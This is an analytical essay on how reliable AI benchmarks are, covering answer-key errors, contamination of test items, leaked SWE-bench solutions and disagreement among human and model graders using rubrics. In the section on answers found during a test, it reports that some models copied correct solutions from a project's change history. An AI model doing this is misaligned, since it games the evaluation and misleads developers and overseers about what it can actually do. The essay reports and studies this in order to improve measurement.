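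The two tests from late 2024 suggest that answer keys are less reliable for harder reasoning. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* puts SimpleQA's error rate at about 3%, while Epoch AI had to correct or remove 42% of FrontierMath's problems. A second person can look up an award winner in minutes but may need days to check a research-level calculation. However, MMLU's virology questions, many of which ask for a single fact, had a higher error rate than FrontierMath.

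## Contamination: what scores do when test items are changed

Outside researchers can rarely search a model's training data for test items, so many of them change the details of each item while keeping the skill it tests, then compare the model's scores on the two versions. In one GSM8K problem, someone sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. If the 48 is changed to 64, the total becomes 96, and a model that has only memorised the original answer will get the new version wrong. A large drop in score across many items suggests that the model memorised some of them.

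Scores can also drop for reasons other than memorisation. The altered items may be harder, for instance because the numbers are larger, or the change may remove useful information. On a short test, the drop may be due to chance. Researchers can check by making the same change to items that can't have leaked, such as those written after the model's training ended. If the change lowers a model's score by 25 points on old public items and by 15 on new ones, memorisation can explain only about 10 points of the drop on the old items.

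Altering test items is a poor way to detect contamination in recall questions. A model that learned the maximum dose of paracetamol from a leaked item will still answer correctly when the question is reworded. Its score won't drop, even though the leak makes that score overstate how well the model answers drug questions in general. Finding such leaks requires new questions about other, equally obscure facts. Studies that only alter items may therefore find more contamination at higher cognitive levels even if leaks inflate scores equally at every level.

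### Program repair, level by level

In *BloomAPR*, Ma, Shin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to automatic program repair, in which a system writes a fix for faulty code and a set of tests checks it. They took 217 faulty functions from Defects4J, a public collection of real Java bugs, and built new versions for several of Bloom's levels. On the original bugs, which they placed under Remember, the best result was 81.57%. After they renamed the variables and functions, the best result in the paper's summary was 43.32%.

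The first version of the paper placed the renamed bugs under Apply, and other researchers repeated the numbers on that basis. Sheppert (2026), in *DepthCharge*, cites them as a 38-point drop between memorising and applying knowledge. But in a 2026 revision, Ma and colleagues moved the renamed bugs to Understand, because renaming changes a program's wording but not its behaviour. Apply now uses small, newly written programs with similar bugs, and Analyze uses bugs with the same root cause in different real projects.

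The revised study covers two repair systems, each with six language models ranging from GPT-3.5 to a GPT-5.4 model. Ma and colleagues also ran a third system, SWE-agent, with three recent models on 190 Python bugs from SWE-bench Lite. The table gives the lowest and highest share of bugs for which a fix passed the tests.

| Level in 2026 | What changes | Java bugs | Python bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
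| Remember | Nothing | 54–83% | 32–61% |
| Understand | Names of variables and functions | 22–58% | 24–55% |
| Apply | A new, small program with a similar bug | 72–94% | 88–96% |
| Analyze | Another real project with the same root cause | 3–23% | 58–72% |

Under the new labels, systems did better on application than on recall, the opposite of what Sheppert reports. On the Python bugs, they also mostly did better on analysis than on recall. Ma and colleagues warn against concluding that application is easier, since the Apply programs are single files with few dependencies. They suggest that analysis went so much better in Python because SWE-agent could search the whole project, while the two Java systems saw only extracts. Project size and access to code therefore probably affect these scores more than cognitive level does.

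The tests at Apply were also easy to pass. On average, 88% of the Java bugs at that level received a fix that passed. Two of the researchers examined the fixes for a sample of 50 bugs and judged that only 43.5% of attempts had repaired the program. One fix, for a function that splits up typed commands, passed because the only test contained a single variable name, but it would have split a longer command incorrectly. Nobody checked the fixes at Remember in the same way, so it is unclear which level would score higher under stricter marking.

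Renaming lowered scores in all 24 comparisons on the Java bugs, and memorising was clearly part of the reason. The training data of one model, StarCoder 2, included the Defects4J projects. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 could describe errors when given little more than a bug's ID. On one bug, both repair systems running GPT-3.5 kept restoring the original function names in the renamed code, even though they had feedback showing that the result failed.

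But renaming also removes information. One version replaced names with meaningless strings, and the other used new names that could be misleading. A human programmer would probably also be slower with such code. To find out how much of the drop comes from memorising, researchers would have to change the names in buggy code that the models can't have seen.

Changing comments is a cleaner test, because adding one removes nothing from the code. Ma and colleagues picked three bugs that all 12 combinations of system and model had fixed, then added or removed comments. Only 74 of 144 attempts still succeeded, and the results were almost as poor when comments were added as when they were removed. Some of the failures may be due to chance, since a system that fixes a bug once can fail on a second try. Results also differed greatly between bugs, with 40 of 48 attempts succeeding on one and only 5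 of 48 on another.

A model can produce a fix identical to the developers' own without having memorised it, because a small bug often has one obvious fix. On the Python bugs, the three models reproduced the reference fix exactly for 10% to 22% of the original bugs, and for 20% to 45% of the newly written bugs at Apply, which they can't have seen.

Altering items at several levels is also slow and expensive. The project took more than six months and cost over $42,800, even though it covered only bugs within a single function and left out the Evaluate and Create levels.

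### School arithmetic with new problems

The best-known studies of altered items concern GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style, called GSM1k, without help from language models. To keep the difficulty the same, the researchers matched the number of steps and the size of the answers. When 19 people tried to pick the one new problem out of a set of five, they succeeded 22% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Another 14 people solved an average of 4.4 new problems in 15 minutes and 4.1 old ones. Two language models released before GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets.

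The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Nearly all versions of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger drops (a rank correlation of about 0.6), which suggests memorisation.

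Even so, memorising accounted for only a small part of most scores. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score didn't drop. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for just that model, so Zhang and colleagues think strong models can solve such problems whether or not they have seen the originals. If so, a leak matters most for models that are near the limit of their ability.

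In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with interchangeable names and numbers, then generated 50 versions of each. For 21 of 25 models, the score on the original 100 problems was above the centre of the scores on the 50 altered sets. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data and aren't capable of genuine logical reasoning.

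They also found it striking that one model, Gemma2-9B, varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst sets. But if a model had an 80% chance of solving each problem, luck alone would typically produce a gap of about 18 points between the best and worst of 50 sets of 100 problems. The count of 21 models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all the models faced the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the altered versions, most models' scores would drop together.

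*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the altered problems contain larger numbers, which makes the originals easier in that respect. The study retested 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for differences in difficulty between templates. Only eight models' scores changed significantly, and the larger numbers could explain the change for four of them. One of the eight, Phi-2, did equally well on both versions when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. For two others, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, the study found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data.

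The other 12 models may still have memorised something, because 100 original problems are too few to reveal a drop of a few points. Still, the retest undermines the broad claim about reasoning. If larger numbers alone can lower a score, the drop doesn't measure how much a model memorised.

Newer results show small changes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) tested three open models with roughly 7 to 32 billion parameters on GSM-Symbolic. Their scores averaged 1.4 points lower than on GSM8K when they reasoned step by step and 4.3 points lower when they answered directly. But a small drop is now harder to interpret because the templates and altered problems have been on the public web since 2024. Developers may have trained models on them, so a contaminated model could do well on both versions.

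*A2RBench* (2026) automatically generates new abstract puzzles and altered versions of them, so models have probably not memorized the originals. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.8% of the originals and 41.0% of the altered puzzles, but its accuracy fell by 4.6 points when the same puzzles used unfamiliar symbols. Scores can therefore drop by that much even when test items have not leaked.

### Altered multiple-choice questions

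Multiple-choice tests should make it possible to compare knowledge and reasoning, since questions on both can have the same format and be altered in the same way. Eltahir and colleagues applied answer pooling to MMLU-Pro, which mixes knowledge and reasoning, and to GPQA, which leans more towards multi-step scientific reasoning. The table shows three of their eleven models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, ordinary | MMLU-Pro, pooled | GPQA, ordinary | GPQA, pooled |
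|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 89% | 89% | 81% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 73% | 52% | 51% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 69% | 66% | 51% |

Five of the eleven models lost more points on GPQA and six lost more on MMLU-Pro, so neither test was consistently more sensitive. The drops are also weak evidence about leaks, because the correct option stays in the pooled list word for word and a model that has memorised it can still pick it out.

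Salido and colleagues (2025) used a method that targets memory more directly. As Eltahir and colleagues explain, they replaced the correct option with "none of the others", so a model that merely recognises a familiar answer can no longer find it. But some models avoid such options for other reasons. When Eltahir and colleagues removed correct answers from questions about a passage and offered "none of these", the models still chose a wrong answer 10% to 56% of the time. A model that tends to do this would lose points under Salido's method even if it had never seen the test.

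Changing a recall question can also make it harder, as reversing the questions did in Calderon and Yona's work. A drop in score may then reflect how a model retrieves facts, regardless of whether it learned them from a leaked test or an encyclopedia.

### Leaked solutions in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from 12 public Python projects, gives reason to doubt that complex tasks are safe from memorising. Given a description of a problem and the project's code, the model must write a change that passes tests it can't see. This takes analysis to find the fault and requires the model to create something new to fix it. Yet the original fixes are on the public web, along with release notes and discussions.

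OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 prompted three models for up to 15 turns per task to elicit details of the task. All three could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, produced the description and the exact fix. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 reproduced a fix from a short piece of the description.

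The audit also found faulty tests. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%, or about 82 problems. That percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that models often fail are more likely to be faulty, but those 82 problems alone make up 16% of the full set.

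The most common flaw was tests that require details the problem description doesn't state. In one problem, the tests import a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions, so a correct solution that names the function differently fails. Other tests check features the description leaves out. For example, one description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also cover two more.

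Leaks and faulty tests together can turn a programming task into a recall task. One problem requires an "edit_only" parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the Django project's release notes. A model that hadn't been trained on those notes would have to guess. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, or 6.2% of the benchmark. That is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%).

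Leaks probably don't explain that whole rise, since a capable model can sometimes guess a name from the style of the surrounding code. OpenAI gives examples of leaked tasks but didn't count them or compare scores on altered versions. Its audit therefore shows that models memorised some solutions, but not how many points this added. The examples also involve changes of only a few lines, which are easier to memorise than a long program.

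OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks. The same kind of questioning revealed fewer leaks there, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. That might be because long solutions are harder to memorise or because the test is newer. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores still rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Similarly, private tests in Akhtar and colleagues' sample saturated about as often as public ones.

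OpenAI withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after estimating that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken. Its reviewers didn't fully agree on which ones. Researchers assisted by AI agents marked 200 of the 731 tasks as broken, and a team of software engineers marked 249. The engineers said the main problem was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers said so for 4.1%.

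*SWE-ABS* (2026) reports that one in five "solved" SWE-Bench fixes is wrong. Its stronger tests exposed weaknesses in the existing tests about as often on SWE-Bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, although the best system scored 33 points lower on Pro. The tests for the harder tasks were therefore about as good as those for the easier ones. The wrongly accepted fixes also complicate the rival explanation based on checkable answers. A program can mark code in seconds, but people still have to decide what it should check, and experienced engineers disagree about whether the checks are right.

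### Answers found during a test, and leaked rubrics

A model can also find an answer during a test, even if its training data are clean. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's change history. After the switch to another test, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the firm's coding index and overtook a rival system. Removing test items from training data can't prevent this copying, so test builders have to delete the later changes from the project or block access to them.

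For an open-ended task, the rubric or a reference answer may leak, and the damage depends on how graders use it. A leaked rubric for the paracetamol trial might award marks for naming a control group, a sample size and a plan for patients who drop out, and a model could name all three without designing a sensible trial. The hidden tests in SWE-bench Verified work much like a rubric, and a model can meet a requirement such as "edit_only" because it has seen it before. If graders compare whole answers and reward sound judgement, knowing the rubric may help less, but a memorised expert answer could still win.

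Altering an open-ended task may not expose such a leak. A model that has memorised a good trial design for paracetamol can adapt it to ibuprofen by changing the dose and a few side effects, so its score may hardly drop even though it is reusing another person's design. Test builders can reduce the risk by keeping tasks private, as OpenAI does with GDPval, a test of professional work. Experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the results, which OpenAI describes as resource-intensive.

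### How to compare leaks across levels

BloomAPR comes close to comparing cognitive levels, but its levels also differ in project size, test quality and amount of available code. It can't show how much leaked test items raise scores at each level, because the researchers didn't control what the models were trained on.

Researchers could test this directly by writing questions at several cognitive levels about the same subject and adding a randomly chosen half of each level to a model's training data. The inflation at each level would be the score on leaked items minus the score on withheld ones. The earlier experiment in which researchers trained a small model on six benchmarks shows that this is feasible. To separate the effect of checkability from that of level, each level would need both items with a fixed answer key and items that people have to judge. The researchers would also have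 to compare leaks of exact copies, paraphrases, worked solutions and rubrics, since each may help more at some levels than at others.

Such a study would need many items. Suppose models get about half of them right, and leaks inflate scores by five points more at one level than at another. Each level would need about 1,600 leaked and 1,600 withheld items, or 6,400 across the two levels, for that difference to be twice its standard error. Training a second copy of the model on the withheld half would reduce the number, because researchers could compare results on the same item with and without a leak. Open-ended items would require more items or several graders for each answer, because disagreement between graders adds noise.

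## Grading written answers against a rubric

Graders can't mark a free explanation or a research report with a fixed key, so test builders often write a rubric and have people or a model check each answer against its criteria. Because rubrics are used for answers ranging from lists of symptoms to business plans, studies of them could show whether graders disagree more at higher cognitive levels.

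### From criteria to a total

Suppose an exam asks why a paracetamol overdose damages the liver, and two graders mark this answer from a student: "The liver turns some of the drug into a poison. It can usually clear this, but after an overdose there is too much, and liver cells die."

| Criterion | Points | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the liver turns part of the drug into a toxic by-product | 3 | Met | Met |
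| Explains why the body can no longer neutralise the by-product | 4 | Met | Not met |
| Says that the by-product kills liver cells | 2 | Met | Met |
| Total | 9 | 9 (100%) | 5 (56%) |

Grader A accepts "there is too much" as an explanation. Grader B wants the student to say that the liver runs out of glutathione, the substance that neutralises the by-product. They agree on two of the three criteria, but their totals differ by 44 percentage points because the third carries the most points.

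Some rubrics also subtract points, for instance when an answer recommends something dangerous. The total is then:

score = sum of the points for all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

### HealthBench: doctors marking medical advice

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well models respond in 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed it with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote the rubrics. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, and a model grader decides whether an answer meets it.

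Doctors also marked answers against 34 criteria that recur across conversations, to test how far such marks can be trusted. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these marks from 186 doctors in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. In nearly every case, exactly two doctors judged the same answer on the same criterion. The doctors disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

The doctors marked 77% of criteria as met, so they would agree about 65% of the time by chance (0.77² + 0.23²), and kappa is only about 0.36. Two doctors agreed with each other about as often as either would have agreed with a program that marked every criterion as met.

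OpenAI compares its model grader with the doctors using macro F1, which penalises such a program. For each of the two verdicts, "met" and "not met", the calculation is:

F1 = 2 × cases where both gave the verdict / (cases where the model gave it + cases where the doctor gave it)

Macro F1 is the average of the two results. Suppose a model and a doctor each mark 77 of 100 cases as met and agree on 67 of those, which means they also agree on 13 of the 23 cases that each marks as not met. The F1 is 0.87 for "met" and 0.57 for "not met", so the macro F1 is 0.72. The program that marks everything as met would get 0.87 and 0, for a macro F1 of about 0.44.

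GPT-4.1, the original model grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against doctors' judgments. Doctors scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme of the conversation, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. Newer models may not do much better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five of them vote on a sample of the same data, and the majority verdict scored 0.68. The sample excluded cases where the doctors had tied, which should have made the task easier, but the models ran at low reasoning settings.

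The kind of criterion explained little of the doctors' disagreement. They disagreed on 19% of cases about hedging (how an answer handles uncertainty) and 30% of cases about seeking missing context, and the rates for the five other groups of cases fell in between. Differences between the 34 criteria accounted for only 4% to 7% of the variation in disagreement.

Borgohain and Mariathas also had three language models sort the wording of the criteria into factual, procedural and normative, where normative wording calls for a value judgement. This comes close to comparing recall with evaluation. More normative wording was associated with more disagreement, but an increase of one standard deviation would raise the disagreement rate only from 22.5% to about 26%. The three models often disagreed about which criteria were normative (kappa of 0.43), so the true effect may be larger.

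Doctors disagreed on 28% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed on only 13% when the medical evidence was uncertain, the same rate as when nothing was unclear. Doctors can agree that nobody knows the best treatment, and that a good answer should say so, but they fill in missing details about a patient in different ways.

Missing information doubled the rate of disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Percentages this low are normal when the outcome is whether two particular people differ. The low percentage for the kind of criterion therefore doesn't prove that the kind is irrelevant, although disagreement rates also differ only moderately between kinds.

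Doctors rarely disagreed about clearly good answers and disagreed most about borderline ones. This is partly arithmetic, since when nearly every doctor passes an answer, few are left to disagree. Individual doctors may also be inconsistent, but the data can't show this because none of them marked the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

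### How the marking scale and the wording change agreement

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks that ask for a research report, on subjects from business planning to historical analysis. For every task, one person drafted the criteria, a second reviewed them and a third made a final check. All had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject. Each criterion is worth between −5 and 5 points, and a report must meet those worth 4 or 5 to be acceptable.

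Nine people marked 303 reports, and three model graders marked the same ones. The models' macro F1 against the human marks was between 0.72 and 0.76 on yes-or-no marks, and between 0.53 and 0.57 with "partially satisfied" as a third option.

Sharma and colleagues produced the yes-or-no marks by merging "partially satisfied" into "not satisfied", so the task and the judgements were the same under both scales. An invented set of 100 marks shows how much merging alone can change the results.

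| | Model: satisfied | Model: partially | Model: not satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: satisfied | 38 | 8 | 4 |
| Person: partially | 8 | 5 | 7 |
| Person: not satisfied | 4 | 7 | 19 |

The F1 is 0.76 for "satisfied", 0.25 for "partially" and 0.63 for "not satisfied", for an average (macro F1) of 0.55. After "partially" and "not satisfied" are merged, the F1 is 0.76 for both remaining verdicts. Macro F1 rises by 21 points even though the original judgments are unchanged, because disagreements between "partially" and "not satisfied" no longer count. Kappa rises by less, from 0.39 to 0.52.

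Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without separating the systems better. The three systems they tested finished in the same order on both scales. But merging discards information about answers like the one on liver damage, which may deserve half the points for the disputed criterion.

Writing a report that combines many sources is more demanding than giving most medical advice, yet agreement on yes-or-no marks was slightly higher for the reports than for HealthBench. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because macro F1 tends to be higher when the two verdicts are about equally common, and the reports failed more of their criteria than the HealthBench answers did.

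In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models mark the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. People and models agreed most on the 0–5 scale and least on the 0–10 scale, even though all three allowed fractions. A model's marks stayed consistent across scales when the criteria were fairly objective, such as how similar two sentences are, but shifted more for summaries and chatbot answers.

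The wording of the criteria also affects agreement. In the study of research reports, adding short examples to the criteria raised agreement on yes-or-no marks by 1 to 3 points, while having a language model expand them with its own qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 20 points. Han and Kim found no such drop when a model rewrote a rubric under instructions not to add new requirements, so the extra content is more likely to have caused the drop than the rewriting itself.

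### Agreement on students' answers

Human graders can agree very well when each criterion covers one specific point. In *BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026), a language model split the official answers to written questions from Brazilian university entrance exams into yes-or-no criteria. Two people made the same 200 yes-or-no judgements and agreed on 94.5% of them (kappa of 0.82). The model grader agreed with them less often, with kappas of 0.69 and 0.64. However, language models wrote the answers being graded, and students' answers may be messier.

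In *Can Large Language Models Make the Grade?* (2024), qualified teachers marked school pupils' short answers as right or wrong. They agreed 87% of the time (kappa of 0.75), and agreement was only weakly related to the subject or difficulty of the question. They typically disagreed when an answer contained some correct information but left out something important or added a mistake. The doctors had the same trouble with borderline answers.

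*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 longer answers by students of economics and medicine, each rated by two to five people. In the economics tasks, students argue for and against something, such as using personalised nudges to save energy. Some criteria are formal, such as whether the answer reaches a conclusion. Others require the grader to rate coherence, count arguments or judge whether the economics makes sense.

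One formal criterion is only whether the student made a serious attempt, and raters said yes 94% of the time. With marks this lopsided, raters would agree about 89% of the time by chance, so a low kappa wouldn't show that the criterion is hard to judge.

Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or raised agreement on 91 of the 103 criteria. This result somewhat overstates the models' performance, because Baumartz and colleagues tried about 50 combinations on each task. It is also easier to replace a rater without lowering agreement when the raters already agree poorly.

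### Agreement by cognitive level

Few studies report how often human graders agree at different cognitive levels. In *Revolutionizing Educational Assessment* (Abadam-Eremeev, Seng and colleagues, 2025), six medical faculty members marked answers from 21 students on a scale of 0 to 5. Six accounts of Bing Chat, an older Microsoft chatbot, marked the same answers. The table gives agreement as Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently from kappa.

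| Type of question | Subject | Agreement among faculty | Agreement among Bing Chat accounts | Mean faculty mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Three signs of a blood disorder | 0.16 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| Explanation | Why red cells sickle | 0.16 | 0.54 | 2.2 |
| Recall and application | The vessels a catheter passes through | 0.25 | 0.31 | 2.4 |
| Application | What would relax a patient's lung vessels | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.9 |
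| Analysis | Which cells a biologist probably used | 0.21 | 0.42 | 2.5 |

Faculty agreed least on recall and explanation and most on application, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. But there was only one question of each type. Also, most answers to the application question were poor, and graders easily agree on answers that deserve almost no credit.

The recall question shows why answers about simple facts can be hard to grade. It required at least three "notable" signs, so graders had to decide which signs counted. The shared rubric made this harder because it based marks on the number of missing "details" but didn't list what those details were.

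More studies compare model graders with people, and most find that agreement falls at higher cognitive levels. *Automatic Short-Answer Grading in Sustainability Education* (Emirtekin and Özarslan, 2026) compared four models with human raters on 232 answers from a university course. Agreement declined as the criteria moved up Bloom's taxonomy and was notably low for higher-order skills.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon et al., 2026) found a steady decline across four levels in 1,200 answers to an exam on computer commands. The levels aren't purely cognitive, because a command's level is the higher of two ratings, one for the thinking it requires and one for how much it can change the computer. For example, the command "kill", which stops a running program, is at the top level, although using it can take a single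 short line.

Other studies found smaller differences. In *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026), weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, was 0.73 on written questions and 0.67 on analysis questions, but the samples were only 80 and 120 answers. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) reports that three models matched instructors better on software testing than on topics that require design reasoning. *ChatGPT for automated grading of short answer questions in mechanical ventilation* (2025) found the poorest agreement on criteria with subjective wording and criteria that require specialist knowledge, which a grader may lack at any cognitive level.

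A drop in agreement between models and people at higher cognitive levels has two possible causes. People may disagree more among themselves at those levels, as the hypothesis predicts, or the models may be worse at grading them. Distinguishing between these causes requires measuring how often human graders agree with each other at each level, on the same answers the models graded.

### Agreement among model graders

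Model graders often agree with one another more than with people. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) found this in nearly all comparisons on graduate students' essays. The models may share the same mistakes, so developers who take their agreement as a sign that the marks are right could be misled.

Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, separated the two possibilities by having three human raters and five models grade the same 1,182 answers in eight Indian languages. The table shows average correlations between pairs of graders.

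| What graders judged | Two people | Two models | A model and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer meets the task's requirements | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains made-up claims | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On language, two models agreed with each other as well as two people did, but a model and a person agreed only 58% as well. Mukherjee and colleagues classify the first criterion as objective because graders can verify its requirements. On that criterion, a model and a person agreed 88% as well as two people did, and the people also agreed better among themselves. The same graders scored the same answers on both criteria, so this result supports the rival explanation based on checkability, though it rests on a single objective criterion.

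Han and Kim tested whether clearer rubrics would help. They split existing rubrics into 75 small criteria and had five models mark a sample of answers. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, then rewrote the criteria the models disagreed on most, without seeing any human marks. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other criteria. The five models then marked new answers with each version.

On news summaries, agreement among the models rose from 0.58 to 0.65 after the targeted rewriting, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance. Rewriting the control criteria left it at 0.57. But agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change after the targeted rewriting (the rank correlation was 0.50 before and 0.49 after). The data are compatible with a gain of about 0.02 or a loss of about 0.04.

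Neither kind of agreement clearly changed on medical or everyday conversations. The medical data were a weak test because the rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of cases. Three of the five graders, including the one that rewrote the criteria, were Claude models, so the new wording may have suited Claude models especially well.

Clarifying a criterion can make graders agree on the wrong mark, as the liver answer shows. If someone changes the disputed criterion to "names glutathione", both graders will mark it as not met. But if the examiner wanted to know whether the student understood that the liver's defences were overwhelmed, grader A's original mark was right. A model that rewrites a criterion without human marks cannot determine which reading the examiner intended.

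Models can even agree on an obvious error. An answer meets one HealthBench criterion only if it doesn't ask the user for more information. In a trial with invented answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that one answer broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also wrongly marked it as met.

### Whether finer criteria help

Test builders can reply that graders disagree because the criteria are too broad, and that splitting them up would help. Averaging supports this. If two graders' marks on a single criterion correlate at r, their totals over k similar criteria correlate more strongly:

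correlation of totals = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r is 0.4 and there are ten criteria, the totals correlate at 0.87. The formula assumes that the criteria all measure the same quality and that graders make independent mistakes. A misunderstanding that affects several criteria won't average out.

On the exam about computer commands, giving models the full, detailed rubric also improved their agreement with the instructors, and the quality of the rubric mattered more than the choice of model.

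However, a criterion can become easy to mark because it no longer measures quality. One Brazilian exam question asks what role ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, plays when a muscle contracts. The official answer is that ATP provides the energy to separate the links between two proteins, actin and myosin. The rubric splits this into three criteria: the answer says that ATP provides energy, mentions the separation of the links, and names both proteins.

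A student who names the proteins and says that ATP provides energy gets two-thirds of the marks without explaining the mechanism. Taken literally, the rubric would even give full marks to the false statement that ATP provides energy to prevent the links between actin and myosin from separating. The question asks for an explanation, but graders can award most of the marks by looking for remembered terms. Splitting an answer into small points can thus lower the cognitive level needed to earn marks.

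Graders can then agree more but measure quality less accurately. For example, if their overall impressions have a reliability of 0.5 and would correlate with true quality at 0.9 without random error, the actual correlation is 0.9 × √0.5, or 0.64. If a checklist has a reliability of 0.9 but captures less of what matters, so that it would correlate with true quality at 0.5 without random error, the actual correlation is only 0.5 × √0.9, or 0.47.

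Han and Kim's experiment partly tests this problem because it measured agreement among graders separately from agreement with experts. On news summaries, splitting the rubrics into small criteria, before any rewriting, slightly lowered agreement among the models (from 0.58 to 0.56) and did not detectably change agreement with experts. But each model still gave a single mark for each quality, such as coherence, so there were no separate marks to average. In a more direct test, graders would mark the same answers with a broad rubric and, criterion by criterion, with a detailed one, while other experts compared whole answers without seeing either rubric. Some of the answers would use all the right terms but get the reasoning wrong. If graders agreed more when using the detailed rubric but gave these answers high marks, the rubric would have made grading easier by measuring something other than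 the intended skill.

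## Grading created work: stories, research plans and mathematical proofs

Stories, research plans and mathematical proofs all belong at the Create level, but they differ in how fully they can be checked. A program can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, but it can't tell whether a research plan will lead to a discovery or whether a story's ending is earned. If cognitive level determines how much graders disagree, they should disagree about equally on all three, but if checkability does, they should disagree about stories and plans and hardly at all about formal proofs.

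### Research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a language model to write research plans for goals taken from published papers, such as designing a system that keeps the documentation of software tools up to date without human help. For each of 100 goals in machine learning, three experts compared a plan the model wrote before this training with one it wrote after. They had 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time.

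Three other models made the same comparisons, with these results:

| Model grader | Agreement with the expert majority | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% | 0.08 |

GPT-5 and Gemini matched the experts almost equally often, but Gemini's kappa is much lower because it chose the trained model's plan more often. On the full set of test goals, Gemini chose that plan 80% of the time and GPT-5 62%. Together with the kappas, these rates imply that the expert majority favoured the trained model's plan in roughly 74% of comparisons. A grader that always chose that plan would therefore have matched the experts about as often as Gemini did, but with a kappa of 0. The difference between the two kappas could still be due to chance, since their margins of error are 0.20 and 0.23.

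The experts may not have agreed much with one another either. They were unanimous on 33 goals, 31 times for the trained model and twice against it. If each expert had independently had a 70% chance of favouring the trained model's plan, all three would have chosen it 34% of the time (0.7³) and rejected it 3% of the time (0.3³), giving about 37 unanimous verdicts in 100. The actual count therefore gives no sign that the experts could agree on which goals the trained model had handled badly, though they scored plans from 1 to 10, so ties may have hidden some agreement. Their votes are good evidence that training helped on average, but one expert's verdict on one pair of plans is only weak evidence of which is better.

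Goel and colleagues report that models generally agreed better with experts on objective criteria. GPT-5 matched the expert majority 84% of the time on whether a plan meets the stated requirements, and 66% on whether it is clear enough to carry out. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.33 on both. The trained model won 77% of the experts' votes on requirements and 44% on clarity, so a grader could more easily match the majority by chance on requirements.

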